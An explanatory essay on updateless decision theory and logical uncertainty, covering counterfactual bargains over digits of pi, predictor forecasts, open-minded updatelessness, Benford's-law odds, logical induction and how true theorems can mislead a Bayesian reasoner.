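In the straight bet, a program that calculates the digit guesses "even" in one theory and "odd" in the other, so it wins in both. An agent choosing a guess directly would see only an even-odds gamble. In the counterfactual bargain, the program that calculates the digit refuses to pay when the digit is even, so it loses the reward when the digit is odd. UDT1.5 therefore calculates the digit for the bet and pays in the bargain, without any rule about which calculations it may do.

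This gives the AI and its successor the same policy, but only "given a suitable prior", according to the notes. Someone still has to decide which theories the agent starts with and how much weight each gets. An agent that starts with no weight on the theory in which the digit is odd will refuse to pay.

### Whether the predictor's question has an answer

Before rewarding the agent, the predictor has to work out what the agent would do if the digit were different. A commenter under Slepnev's 2012 post doubted that this makes sense. Suppose the digit is odd, and the agent would check it before paying. The predictor then has to work out what the agent would have done after verifying that the digit was even, but this can't happen because the check would show that the digit is odd. The predictor could instead imagine that the agent miscalculated, but then the problem is partly about whether the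 agent should trust its own reasoning.

Nesov had proposed a way round this in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. The predictor performs "surgery" on the agent's program by finding the step that works out whether the digit is odd and reversing its result. Nesov's example uses the 10,001st digit, which is 5, and an agent that pays only if the digit is odd. The program pays as written but not after the surgery, so the predictor concludes that the agent would refuse if the digit were even and withholds the $10,000.

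A commenter, evidently Dai, asked about a predictor that used 0 instead of a digit of pi. How would it work out what the agent would do if 0 were odd? Nesov replied that knowledge of a distant digit of pi comes from one identifiable procedure, whereas the fact that 1 is odd affects so much of the program that replacing it would be very hard. He thought the difference was one of degree. Another commenter asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone doing long multiplication would get 38, but a computer working in binary might never use the fact that 3 × 3 = 9, in which case there would be nothing to replace.

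Dai concluded that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if the digit were even. The answer depends on the details of the predictor's program. An agent that knew those details and expected a large enough reward would rewrite itself to suit them, whatever decision procedure it started with. He thought the problem would be well defined if the predictor instead predicted what the agent would do if told that the digit was even. The predictor could then run the agent's program on that message.

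An agent with a reliable calculator can exploit this change by adopting a policy of paying only if its calculation contradicts the predictor. An honest predictor never makes a false request, so the agent never pays. But when the digit is odd, the predictor tests the agent on the false message "the digit is even", finds that it would pay, and gives it $10,000. To prevent this, the predictor has to falsify the result of the agent's calculation as well as the message, as in Nesov's surgery.

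Slepnev preferred a rule based on the lengths of proofs. The predictor compares the statements "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", and believes whichever has the much shorter proof. If the digit is odd, both can be proved, because anything follows from a false statement. For an agent designed to pay on an even digit, the proof that it pays can be short. If the digit is even, the agent's calculation returns "even", and its program then makes it pay. To prove that it refuses, one has to go through the whole calculation of the digit, find that it is odd, and derive the refusal from the contradiction.

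One commenter asked what would happen if the digit had a very short proof. The agent might then be unable to arrange a shorter proof that it pays, and penalising it for that seemed unfair. The reply was that a logical coin may need to be harder to settle than simple facts about the agent. If the coin were a statement as plain as 1 = 1, even a CDT agent would not have committed to paying, because it would have known the answer in advance.

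The proof-length rule gives meaning to the predictor's question for a distant digit of pi, but it gives a clear answer only if the agent's program is easier to analyse than the digit. It also doesn't tell the agent whether to pay. Dai's bargain avoids part of the difficulty because the problem can be stated without a predictor's forecast. A commenter under Slepnev's post said that the staples maximiser's view of what the paperclip maximiser would have done is part of the solution, not the description of the problem. Another commenter was not convinced that this made much difference, since the deal is fair only if the paperclip maximiser would have received control in the impossible world.

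### How far back ignorance should reach

If an agent should sometimes act on odds it no longer holds, it needs to know which earlier odds to use. Someone who has never calculated the millionth digit of pi can consider it equally likely to be even or odd, but hardly anyone designing an AI is unsure whether 1 + 1 = 2.

Slepnev suggested looking at the moment when an agent makes its most general commitment about the future. For an AI, the earliest such moment seems to be when its programmer writes it, so whether the AI pays should depend on the programmer's uncertainty. A programmer who knows the first digit of pi but not the millionth would write an AI that refuses a bargain about the first and pays in a bargain about the millionth. At Nesov's stakes, the programmer should want the AI to pay unless the programmer already thought the unfavourable answer was at least 99.01% likely.

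Slepnev's test agrees with most people's intuitions about the easy cases, but it makes the right action depend on the agent's history. Imagine two AIs with the same knowledge and computing power that have each just calculated that a digit is even. The first AI's programmer had looked the digit up, and the second's hadn't. Under the test, the first AI should refuse and the second should pay. One commenter on Dai's post accepted this kind of result, saying that an agent that finds itself refusing probably had luckier designers than it deserved, but should still modify itself to be more updateless in future.

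If the starting point is too early, the agent sets aside so much mathematics that it can no longer understand the offer. Abram Demski, a longtime UDT researcher, describes this problem in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. He wants an agent ignorant enough to pay when the coin is logical, but not so ignorant of the problem's structure that it does something random. To choose well, the agent must set aside the digit but keep the arithmetic it needs to know that $10,000 is more than $100. Demski suspects that when the uncertainty is about logic, updatelessness doesn't work in bargains where one possible self pays for another's gain.

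### Commitments that an agent can revise

An agent can also be wrong to follow its earlier probabilities because it had not thought of something important. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) distinguishes closed-minded agents, which keep to their original plan when they become aware of a new possibility, from open-minded ones. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had known of the possibility, and switches to the plan that would have been best by that prior.

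In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice plays against a predictor that forecasts her perfectly and moves first. She loses 10 if neither driver swerves, 1 if only she swerves, and nothing if only the predictor swerves. Her best policy is to keep going whatever happens, because the predictor foresees this and swerves.

Alice then sees the predictor keep going, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors might be crazy and never swerve. If she now thinks she should have given crazy predictors a probability of p, she loses 10p on average if she keeps going and 1 if she swerves. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves if p is above 1/10, while a closed-minded Alice keeps going and crashes.

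A sane predictor can also exploit Alice's open-mindedness. It can keep going on purpose to put the idea of crazy predictors into her head, and she will swerve. Macé and colleagues describe a more guarded agent, which refuses to revise its plan when doing so would let others exploit it in this way. They prefer the exploitable agent because it follows the policy that is best by the prior it now endorses. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that revoking a commitment gives up value. Macé and colleagues replied that it gives up no expected value by that prior.

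They leave uncertainty about logic for later work. Their definition would not obviously release the paperclip maximiser from its deal, because calculating a digit is different from thinking of a new possibility. Anyone who understands the bargain already knows the digit could turn out odd or even.

### Paying for the same digit every week

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) goes further and imagines a predictor that returns every week, forever, to ask for another $100, explaining that it is still using the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, the predictor would have paid the agent $10,000 for every week in which it predicted that the agent would pay.

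If money keeps the same value, a UDT agent that pays once should pay every time, since the odds before the toss never change. By the hundredth week it has paid $10,000 for the sake of a world that never existed. Demski expects that many readers would feel foolish paying by then, and more so if the predictor uses a digit of pi. He takes this as a sign that UDT conflicts with learning.

His explanation is that decision problems usually give the agent the right prior. A real agent has to start with a broad prior, which includes strange possibilities, and learn what situation it is in. Suppose a UDT agent starts out assigning a 50% chance to living in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is updateful. If the agent actually lives on Earth, it may still refuse Nesov's predictor to please the lizards, however much evidence it sees that it is on Earth.

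Demski considers a condition he calls Eventual Learning. At time t, the agent follows UDT using the beliefs it would have had after updating on everything it had seen by some earlier time f(t), which grows without limit. The agent is therefore updateless only about what it has learned since f(t). For example, an agent that updates on each fact a year late pays the weekly predictor about $5,200 and then stops. It can keep paying a predictor that uses a new coin each week, because the latest toss is always less than a year old.

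Demski does not claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning. In an imagined conversation, a critic tells him that an agent that eventually updates will have a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't. Demski replies that he knows of no proof that UDT agents would leave themselves unchanged, and that an agent with a broad, ignorant prior might well alter itself. The critic also says that a UDT agent gives up money in its current branch only when it has a good reason. Demski answers that a reason based on the prior is good only if the prior is good.

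The conversation then turns to people who know exactly what humans value but are unsure which of two priors best represents human beliefs. If they built a UDT AI that gave both priors equal weight, it might make catastrophic trades for the sake of the wrong one. They would want it to find out which prior was right and update on that. Demski thinks all agents are in a similar position because they are still working out which prior they endorse. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* who helped develop the original idea said that it allowed for new possibilities and also for this kind of revision, through reflection on how to set priors.

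Demski also tries treating the possible worlds as parties to a negotiation. In the example, an agent has $500, and the predictor will visit five times about the same coin. The agent uses Nash bargaining, which maximizes the product of its wealth in the two branches rather than the average, and each side gets $0 if they fail to agree.

| Times the agent pays | Wealth in reward branch | Wealth in asked branch | Average | Product |
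|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | $5,450 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | $10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | $15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | $20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | $25,250 | 0 |

The average is highest if the agent pays all five times, and the product is highest if it pays twice. This matches the feeling that one payment is reasonable and endless payments are not. Demski calls the analysis a toy, and he admits that the agent in the branch where it is asked to pay has no reason to join the negotiation, since it only loses.

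Another commenter suggested that an agent treat physics and logic differently. It would keep acting on its prior about physics, so it would pay when the predictor tosses a coin, but it would learn about logic and eventually act on what it had calculated. Such an agent has less reason to avoid thinking, because it doesn't have to protect its earlier ignorance of mathematics. However, it loses bargains over digits of pi that it would have wanted to accept beforehand, and a weak agent would still prefer to build a successor that accepts them.

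### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

In all of these bargains, an agent that pays gets nothing back in the world it lives in. Chris Leong and Slepnev independently proposed a variant in which it does get something back. The predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 whichever way it lands. It then gives the agent $10,000 if it forecasts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

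| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | +$9,900 | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A CDT agent that sees heads reasons that its reward depends on what it would have done on tails, which it can't affect now, so it refuses and saves $100. It would reason the same way on tails, so it gets nothing on either result, while an agent that always pays gets $9,900. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that refuses when asked to pay ends up with more than one that pays, but here it ends up with less than a consistent payer however the coin falls.

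The fact can also be whether a digit of pi is odd or even. The predictor forecasts how the agent's program would respond to the inputs "odd" and "even", one of which describes an impossible situation. This avoids asking what the agent would do if mathematics were different. An agent that pays on both inputs ends up with $9,900 whatever the digit is. An agent gets nothing if it calculates the digit, dismisses the other input as impossible and keeps its $100, and would do the same for the opposite digit. The agent's response to the impossible input can therefore determine how much money it receives.

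Leong took this as a reason to also pay in counterfactual mugging, including the version with a digit of pi, because it shows that an agent can lose by considering only the branch it is in. Others replied that an agent might pay here for a simpler reason. If it expects to make the same choice on heads and on tails, paying is evidence that it would have paid on the other result and will therefore receive $10,000. An EDT agent that believes the two choices are strongly enough connected would pay for this reason, without caring about worlds that don't exist. One suggested fix is to ask for $200 on tails, so that the agent can't assume it would choose the same way in both cases.

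Even with that repair, the agent receives the money in the actual world. Dai's paperclip maximiser gets no paperclips in return for giving up its universe, so it could pay in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma and still refuse to hand over control.

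## Getting the odds of a mathematical fact from how it was picked

An agent that has calculated a digit of pi may still not know why the predictor chose that digit. A commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argued that the right answer to the bargain depends on the reason. If the predictor tosses a coin instead, the toss "screens off" the predictor's influence, so the agent can judge how likely each branch was without considering the predictor's motives. A digit of pi doesn't screen off that influence, because the predictor may have chosen the digit for its value.

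A coin toss protects the agent only if the predictor sets the terms first and goes ahead however the coin lands. A digit of pi is just as safe if the predictor names the position before it has any idea of the digit. But digits are easier to abuse, because anyone can look up millions of them before making an offer.

Another commenter tried to remove the predictor's motives from the problem. Suppose the agent cares about only one possible world, run by a program in which the predictor always uses the millionth digit of pi. A reply said that the agent would then need to know where the program came from. If another predictor wrote it, that predictor may have chosen the digit for its value. If the program is the laws of physics, nobody chose the digit, and the agent can treat it like an ordinary coin toss. However, the laws of physics seldom resemble a bargain with a predictor, and they would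 never require an agent to accept one that depends on 2 + 2 = 5.

The commenter had a quantum coin in mind. Someone objected that quantum physics is irrelevant to decision theory, since people with limited computing power would see what looks like random noise even in a deterministic universe. The objection is correct for working out what the bargain is worth, and the coin in Nesov's original problem is deterministic too. The agent only needs the result to be independent of how the predictor set the terms, and a quantum coin is a simple way to guarantee that.

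### A toss that picks the test

The commenter who distrusted logical coins then suggested a fix. The predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to check that the millionth digit of pi is odd or that it is even. Suppose the agent has to pay if the digit passes the check.

| | Toss picks "odd" | Toss picks "even" |
|---|---|---|
| Digit is odd | Asked branch | Reward branch |
| Digit is even | Reward branch | Asked branch |

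Each row contains one asked branch and one reward branch, so the agent has an even chance of each whatever the digit is. If p is the agent's probability that the digit is odd, its chance of being asked is

q = p × ½ + (1 − p) × ½ = ½.

The p cancels out, so the agent doesn't need a logical prior. Paying is worth $4,950 at Nesov's stakes, whether the agent has never thought about the digit or has known it for years. The coin doesn't have to be fair. If it picks "odd" with probability b, then q lies between b and 1 − b, and paying is the better policy for any digit as long as b is between about 1% and 99%.

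The same method works even for a fact as plain as 2 + 2 = 4. The predictor tosses a coin to choose between the statements "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5", and asks for $100 if the chosen statement is true. An agent asked to pay only has to imagine that the coin landed the other way, not that 2 + 2 = 5. The predictor would then have chosen the false statement and rewarded the agent for being willing to pay.

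So Nesov's reason for refusing, that the other world is impossible, doesn't apply. The agent also doesn't have to forget the digit while remembering the rest of arithmetic, which was Demski's worry in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. UDT agents pay, and so do FDT agents that choose whole policies. CDT and EDT agents still refuse, because they update on the toss.

The repair works only if the predictor makes the right forecast in the reward branch. Suppose the digit is odd and the toss picks "even". The predictor could forecast what the agent would have done if the toss had picked "odd" and the agent had been asked for $100. That request could really have happened, so the predictor can run the agent's program on it. An agent that pays when asked loses $100 after one toss result and gains $10,000 after the other, as in the standard bargain.

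If the predictor instead asks what the agent would have done had the digit been even, it forecasts the agent's response to an impossible request. Unless the predictor also falsifies the result of the agent's calculation, the agent can again plan to pay only when that result contradicts the predictor. The agent then averages $5,000 without ever paying.

A commenter on Dai's bargain over paperclips and staples suggested choosing the position at random instead, by drawing a number from 1 to 84 and checking that digit of pi. If the 3 before the decimal point counts as the first digit, exactly 42 of the first 84 digits are odd, so the chance of an odd digit is one half. Other ranges give different odds. For example, 30 of the first 50 digits after the decimal point are odd. A random position also makes the prediction harder, because the predictor has to work out what the agent would do if the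 digit at that position were different.

### Numbers picked because we have ten fingers

Another commenter challenged the repair with a predictor that uses no randomness. It checks whether the ten-billionth digit of pi is 0, 2 or 5, and rewards the agent if it is. It picked these numbers "because we have ten fingers". To choose between rewarding and punishing, it looked for a letter in "reward" or "punish" that comes second, fifth or tenth in the alphabet, and found only the "e" in "reward", which is fifth.

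The commenter who proposed the toss answered that the chance of a reward should be 0.3, provided the agent could verify that the predictor had no other reason for its choice. The answer would be the same for the tenth digit of pi after the decimal point, even though anyone can look it up and find that it is 5, which brings the reward. If all the digits that didn't bring a reward led to a request for payment, a policy of paying would be worth 0.3 × $10,000 − 0.7 × $100 = $2,930 at Nesov's stakes.

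The challenger replied, "welcome to logical uncertainty". The rule is deterministic, so a predictor that applied it again would get the same digit. The figure of 0.3 is what the agent should expect from rules chosen for reasons unrelated to pi. It also assumes that each digit from 0 to 9 is about equally common in pi, which mathematicians have not proved. The other commenter did not object to logical uncertainty, and said the point was that a predictor making an honest attempt at randomness can't keep extracting money from the agent. An agent could therefore go on paying even when the answer was obvious.

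The condition that the predictor had no other reason is important because there are many innocent-looking reasons for choosing a number, such as the number of fingers on two hands, months in a year or letters in the agent's name. Suppose the predictor tries several independent rules like these, each with a 30% chance of favouring the agent, and presents an unfavourable one whenever it finds one. With three rules, paying is worth 0.3³ × $10,100 − $100 = $172.70. With four, it is worth −$18.19, so refusing is the better policy.

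The challenger also proposed using whichever version of the bargain has the shortest description in Python. This gives the predictor less choice, but it could still decide which version of Python to use and what counts as part of the description.

### The first digit of a power tower

Even if nobody picked the fact to harm the agent, its odds may not be even. An example from LessWrong uses the number

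2^(2^(2^(2^2))) = 2^65,536,

which has 19,729 digits and begins with a 2. The predictor shows the agent its source code. The program calculates the first digit of this number and asks for $10 if the digit is even. If the digit is odd, the program forecasts whether the agent would have paid on an even digit, and gives it $9 if so. The agent already knows that the first digit is 2.

In the actual world, paying costs $10 and refusing costs nothing. To decide whether paying could still be the better policy, the agent has to imagine that the first digit is odd. The source code isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether the predictor would exist or run the same program if the digit were odd. If there would be no game in that case, the agent should probably refuse.

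Suppose there is a game in the imagined world. The predictor there has to imagine an even digit and predict what the agent would do. If the situation it imagines matches the agent's real situation, an agent that pays in the real world gets $9 in the imagined world.

The agent still has to decide how much weight to give each world. It can't get the weights from either world alone, because the digit is certain to be even in one and certain to be odd in the other. In the example, the agent sets the weights by imagining that it doesn't know the first digit and asking how likely an even one would then be.

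Benford's law gives the odds. It applies to many collections of numbers that spread over a wide range of sizes, including the powers of 2. A number begins with the digit d if the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is at least log₁₀(d) and less than log₁₀(d + 1). If the fractional parts are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the chance that a number begins with d is the width of that interval:

P(d) = log₁₀(d + 1) − log₁₀(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

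The chances for 2, 4, 6 and 8 are 17.61%, 9.69%, 6.69% and 5.12%, which add up to 39.11%. The value of paying is therefore

0.6089 × $9 − 0.3911 × $10 = $1.57.

If a decimal digit of pi is equally likely to be odd or even, the same stakes give an expected value of 0.5 × $9 − 0.5 × $10 = −$0.50. The agent should therefore refuse to pay in this case but pay in the other, even though the payments are identical and it knows that both digits are even.

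One reader proposed a simpler model with two worlds. In one, the agent decides whether to pay, and in the other, the predictor decides whether to reward it. The agent cares equally about both worlds because this is stipulated in the problem. The reply was that this makes sense if the equal weights are part of the problem, but otherwise they need an explanation. The power tower was meant as a case where the weights should be unequal.

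Benford's law gives the weights only if the agent treats the number as a typical large one. The agent could instead compare it with other towers of 2s. The first five are 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and 2^65,536, and all except 16 begin with an even digit. If the agent used that 80% frequency, paying would be worth −$6.20. Five numbers are far too few to justify this estimate, but an agent that imagines not knowing the number's first digit still has to decide which numbers to compare that number with.

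The value of paying also depends heavily on how the predictor chose the losing side. If it asked for money on odd first digits and gave the reward on even ones, paying would be worth −$2.57. If it tossed a fair coin to choose between these terms and the original ones, paying would be worth −$0.50 on average, the same as for a digit of pi. Fair selection makes this offer worse for the agent because the original terms favoured the agent.

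### Why the predictor used that number

A commenter on the power-tower example suggested asking why the predictor used this number, instead of what would happen if its first digit were different. The agent would then need a probability for each number the predictor might have used. Benford's law would give the odds for the first digit of a large power tower, but the predictor might have chosen a digit of pi instead, so the agent would also have to give some weight to every digit being equally likely.

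If the predictor uses a power tower with probability w and a digit of pi otherwise, the chance of an even digit is 0.3911w + 0.5(1 − w), and paying is worth 1.57w − 0.50(1 − w) dollars.

| Chance of a power tower | Chance of an even digit | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.00% | −$0.50 |
| 10% | 48.91% | −$0.29 |
| 24.2% | 47.37% | $0.00 |
| 50% | 44.56% | +$0.53 |
| 100% | 39.11% | +$1.57 |

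Paying breaks even when the chance of a power tower is about 24%. An agent that thinks the predictor will almost certainly use a digit of pi should refuse to pay.

This mixture is useful only if the agent has to respond the same way to both kinds of number, as it would if the predictor told it that some digit was even without revealing which one. If the predictor names the number and forecasts the agent's response to that number, the agent can plan to pay for power towers and refuse for digits of pi. If the two kinds are equally likely, this policy is worth $0.78, compared with $0.53 for always paying.

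Asking why the predictor used a number also doesn't fully replace uncertainty about mathematics. 2^65,536 begins with a 2 every time the predictor uses it. If an agent knows the first digit of each number and is unsure only about which one the predictor will use, it expects no reward for being willing to pay when the number is 2^65,536.

### Uncertainty about the formula and about the program

A commenter under *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* asked how a logical coin is supposed to work. To use the nth digit of pi, the predictor has to choose n and then whether an odd or an even digit counts against the agent. The commenter wanted to know how the agent could be sure these choices were fair.

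The reply distinguished uncertainty about which mathematical statements are true from uncertainty about which program the predictor is running. The workshop's approach gets the odds entirely from uncertainty about mathematics, which the reply acknowledged was a big assumption. The approach also assumes that the predictor always plays, and that nothing in its program makes it leave when the digit favours the agent.

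Suppose an agent is uncertain about both the digit and how the predictor picked it. It gives the millionth digit of pi even odds and thinks there is an 80% chance that the predictor always uses that digit and a 20% chance that the predictor searches for a digit that goes against the agent. The chance q of being asked to pay is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, so paying is worth $3,940 at Nesov's stakes. The possible search raises q above the one half that the agent's logical prior alone would give.

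Mathematics doesn't determine the logical prior either. Somebody has to choose the weights on the theories in the workshop's UDT1.5, and *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016) proposes a different prior that seems likely to work well with UDT. So two agents who know the predictor's whole program can still disagree about the odds.

Another commenter on the workshop notes would not trust the predictor to be fair just because it never lies. An honest predictor could reassure the agent by saying it chose the statement fairly. For example, it might have rolled a die to pick from a set of statements of which half are true, or committed to the bet before calculating the digit, when it thought both outcomes equally likely.

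When the predictor picks the statement by rolling a die, even someone who knows which statements are true can't tell beforehand which branch will follow. A predictor that only avoids calculating the digit can't use the answer against the agent, but an agent that already knows the digit knows which branch it will be in, so the odds are even only if the agent doesn't know the digit either.

One commenter thought a bargain based on 1 = 0 sounded untrustworthy. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the predictor could claim it would have given the agent every possible sum of money at once. A suggested rewording avoids this by having the predictor say it picked a digit of pi by a process whose outcome it couldn't prove. The agent can then imagine the process picking another digit, without having to imagine the same digit having a different value.

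Uncertainty about the program might justify paying even after the agent has calculated the digit. This digit can't lead to a reward, but the predictor might have picked one that would have. A comment in the same thread explains that this may not be enough, because each logical coin has its own request and reward. The agent's response about the millionth digit therefore doesn't affect a reward that depends on its response about the two-millionth. Paying now helps with other coins only if the predictor's forecasts about them depend on the same choice.

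### Whether a prior over predictors is cheating

Slepnev and Nesov argued about this in the comments on Dai's bargain. Nesov said that an agent that knows the digit should keep what it has. Slepnev couldn't see how that could be right, since about half of all logical coins land each way, so with any reasonable prior over the predictors it might meet, an agent does better by always paying. He added that using a prior over predictors was "cheating".

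Nesov agreed that it broke the rules of the thought experiment, because the agent would be coordinating with players in other bargains, while the problem concerns only the agent and its counterpart in this one. Slepnev answered that one could also see the problem as a question about which decision theory is good at solving problems of this kind, and that even odds seemed to capture what it was meant to test. Nesov replied that an agent that keeps everything is good at such problems, because it gets the whole prize in each one, and that sharing all the possible prizes at once is a different problem.

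Nesov said that cooperating is right only to the extent that nobody can isolate the thought experiment from its other possible instances. In that case, he wanted the problem restated to make clear which instances it covers, and Slepnev agreed.

In one example, 100 predictors each use the digit at a different fixed position in pi, and 50 of these digits are even. Each predictor asks the agent for $100 if its digit is even. If its digit is odd, it gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid on an even digit. An agent that always pays gets 50 × $10,000 − 50 × $100 = $495,000 in total, and one that always refuses gets nothing.

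The agent can do slightly better if it can calculate the digits and the predictors forecast its response without interfering with the calculation. It then earns $500,000 by refusing all 50 real requests and planning to pay only on requests that its calculation contradicts. Nesov's agent, which treats each bargain separately, has no reason to pay in this case.

But suppose that each predictor with an odd digit alters the agent's calculation in its forecast so that the result is "even". The agent then sees an even digit in all 100 cases, 50 of them real and 50 in forecasts. Unless it can tell the cases apart some other way, it has to respond the same way in all of them, and paying is better by $495,000. Slepnev's prior over predictors is then part of the decision problem, because one choice determines what happens in all 100 bargains.

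Slepnev's figure of one half also needs an argument, because even if half of all digits are even, the share of predictors that choose a digit favouring the agent may not be half. If that share is h, always paying is worth an average of 10,100h − 100 dollars per predictor, which is positive if h is above about 1%. Someone who thinks that most predictors search for unfavourable digits can therefore still agree with Slepnev's conclusion at these stakes, but not if the reward is $9 and the payment is $10.

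A commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* used a prior over worlds to argue that Dai's paperclip maximiser should hand over its universe. There are presumably many other universes with similar games, and the roles are reversed in about half of them. If updateless agents cooperate everywhere, a paperclip maximiser gains more from the universes that staples maximisers hand over than it loses by handing over its own. On this argument, the digit of pi doesn't matter, and the predictor could find the first two agents with unrelated goals and offer one of them the choice.

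The same commenter also considered an agent that wants as many paperclips and as few staples as possible. An agent with the opposite goal would be equally common, and any gain for one would be a loss for the other. The commenter then asked what would happen if the agent wanted pieces of paper stating that the millionth digit of pi is odd. The argument for cooperating assumes that the agent's goal is unrelated to the fact the predictor checks, but this agent's goal involves that fact.

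Another commenter doubted that bargains over logical coins would be common, and was content with an agent that updates on its calculations. If such bargains did arise, that agent could commit itself to paying, for example by building another agent. Rarity makes preparing for these offers less valuable, but it doesn't change which policy is better, because it reduces the expected gains and losses in the same proportion.

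An agent that is still learning mathematics may also find it hard to treat one bargain in isolation. A logical inductor is a procedure that learns to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. One commenter argued that a logical inductor can reason well about a game only after practising on many similar ones, so in effect it learns from versions of itself that have already played. Such an agent gets its odds for a digit from other problems it considers similar, and a predictor that knows which problems those are can look for an exception.

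## Testing whether the pick was fair

An agent that assigns a 50% chance to the millionth digit of pi being even is treating it as one of many similar digits, about half of which are even. This is safe only if nobody can predict such digits without calculating them and the predictor didn't pick this digit because of its value. Researchers have exact definitions of unpredictability for mathematical facts, but to find out whether the predictor used the digit's value, an agent has to look at how the predictor chose the digit.

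### Facts that behave like coin tosses

Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, start from a fast-growing sequence of powers of 3. The first is 27, the second is 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987, and the third is a tower of 7.6 trillion 3s. They think nobody is likely ever to know the third number's first digit. Benford's law gives a chance of log₁₀(2), or about 30.1%, that it is a 1. But this is the best estimate only if there is no quick way to pick out a subset of the sequence in which a first digit of 1 is unusually common or unusually rare.

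Their definition makes this exact. Number all the sentences of a mathematical language, and let S be an infinite set of these numbers. Every sentence in S must be provable or disprovable, and a program must be able to check within a time limit T(N) whether sentence N belongs to S. Now let W be any program that goes through S and selects some of its members, spending no more than T(N) on each. S is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a constant c such that, for every W and every m of at least 3 for which W selects m or more members,

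|r(m, W) − p| < c × k(W) × √(log log m) / √m.

Here r(m, W) is the share of provable sentences among the first m that W selects, and k(W) is the length of W in bits. The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as m grows, so no quick program can keep selecting sentences that are true more often than p, or less often. Longer programs are allowed a larger deviation because they can contain a list of hand-picked cases.

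The formula comes from a theorem about how far the running frequency of heads strays from a coin's probability of heads. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a biased coin decided which sentences in S were provable, S would satisfy the definition with probability 1. They also give an algorithm whose probabilities converge to p on any irreducible pattern. They assume without proof that the first digits of their powers of 3 form such a pattern.

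Garrabrant and four colleagues reached a related result a year later in *Logical Induction* (2016). A logical inductor's probabilities work like market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be provable, and traders buy and sell at the inductor's prices. The inductor must set its prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

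To define unpredictability here, give each statement in a sequence a weight w between 0 and 1, so that the weights add up to infinity. Let t be 1 for a provable statement and 0 for a disprovable one. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted average

(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

tends to p for every set of weights that a trader could efficiently compute from the inductor's prices. If all the weights are 0 or 1, they simply pick out some of the statements. The theorem is that if an efficient program can list the statements and the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p, the probability the inductor gives to the nth statement on day n tends to p.

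For example, if traders have no efficient way to predict certain very late digits of pi, the inductor learns to give each digit a 10% chance of being a 7 until it can calculate that digit. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) explains that if the inductor kept giving some other figure, a bookie could keep making money by betting against it on one digit after another.

### Why this doesn't protect a single offer

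Both results concern long sequences. In the definition of an irreducible pattern, suppose c is 1 and the selecting program is 100 bits long. After 100 selections, the bound on the difference between r and p is about 12, which rules out nothing because two frequencies can't differ by more than 1. The bound is about 0.49 after 100,000 selections, 0.16 after a million, and about 0.006 after a billion. A predictor that makes one offer selects only one digit, and the definition doesn't restrict programs that select fewer than three digits.

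The bound also covers only programs that keep to the time limit. A predictor that takes longer can calculate the digits and select even ones every time. This isn't a flaw in the definition, because an irreducible pattern at best makes digits as good as coin flips, and even coin flips don't protect an agent from a predictor that sees the results before choosing.

Logical inductors have similar limits. *Logical Induction* gives no bound on how many days the inductor may need before its probabilities come close to p. It also includes a proof that changing an inductor's probabilities on a finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. So one could set every probability to zero on day 23 and still have a logical inductor. If an agent receives its only offer on day 23, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the probabilities it uses are close to p.

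Suppose instead that a predictor makes an offer every day and always picks an even digit. If an efficient program could list the positions it uses, another theorem in *Logical Induction* applies. The inductor eventually gives each statement "this digit is even" a probability near 1, even if the digits take far too long to calculate. An agent that used these probabilities would stop treating the offers as 50-50 bets, though it might have paid many times by then. The theorem doesn't apply if finding the positions takes more computing than an efficient program can do.

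### Misleading an agent with true theorems

A predictor can also influence the odds an agent gives to a digit, without saying anything false. Abram Demski shows how in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, where a "troll" chooses which proofs to show a mathematician, who updates on each one by Bayes' rule.

Let x be a statement that the mathematician is unsure about, and let y be a theorem that the mathematician doesn't yet know is true. The troll proves "x implies y". Because y is true, the implication holds whether or not x is true, so the proof is no evidence about x. But suppose the mathematician initially gave x and y even odds and treated them as independent.

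| Case | Before the proof | After the proof |
|---|---|---|
| x true, y true | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| x true, y false | 1/4 | 0 |
| x false | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The proof rules out one of the ways x could be true and none of the ways it could be false, so the probability of x falls from 1/2 to 1/3. A second theorem of the same kind lowers it to 1/5, and after ten it is 1/1,025. Demski compares this to trusting the axiom of choice less after learning of one of its very strange consequences, the Banach–Tarski paradox.

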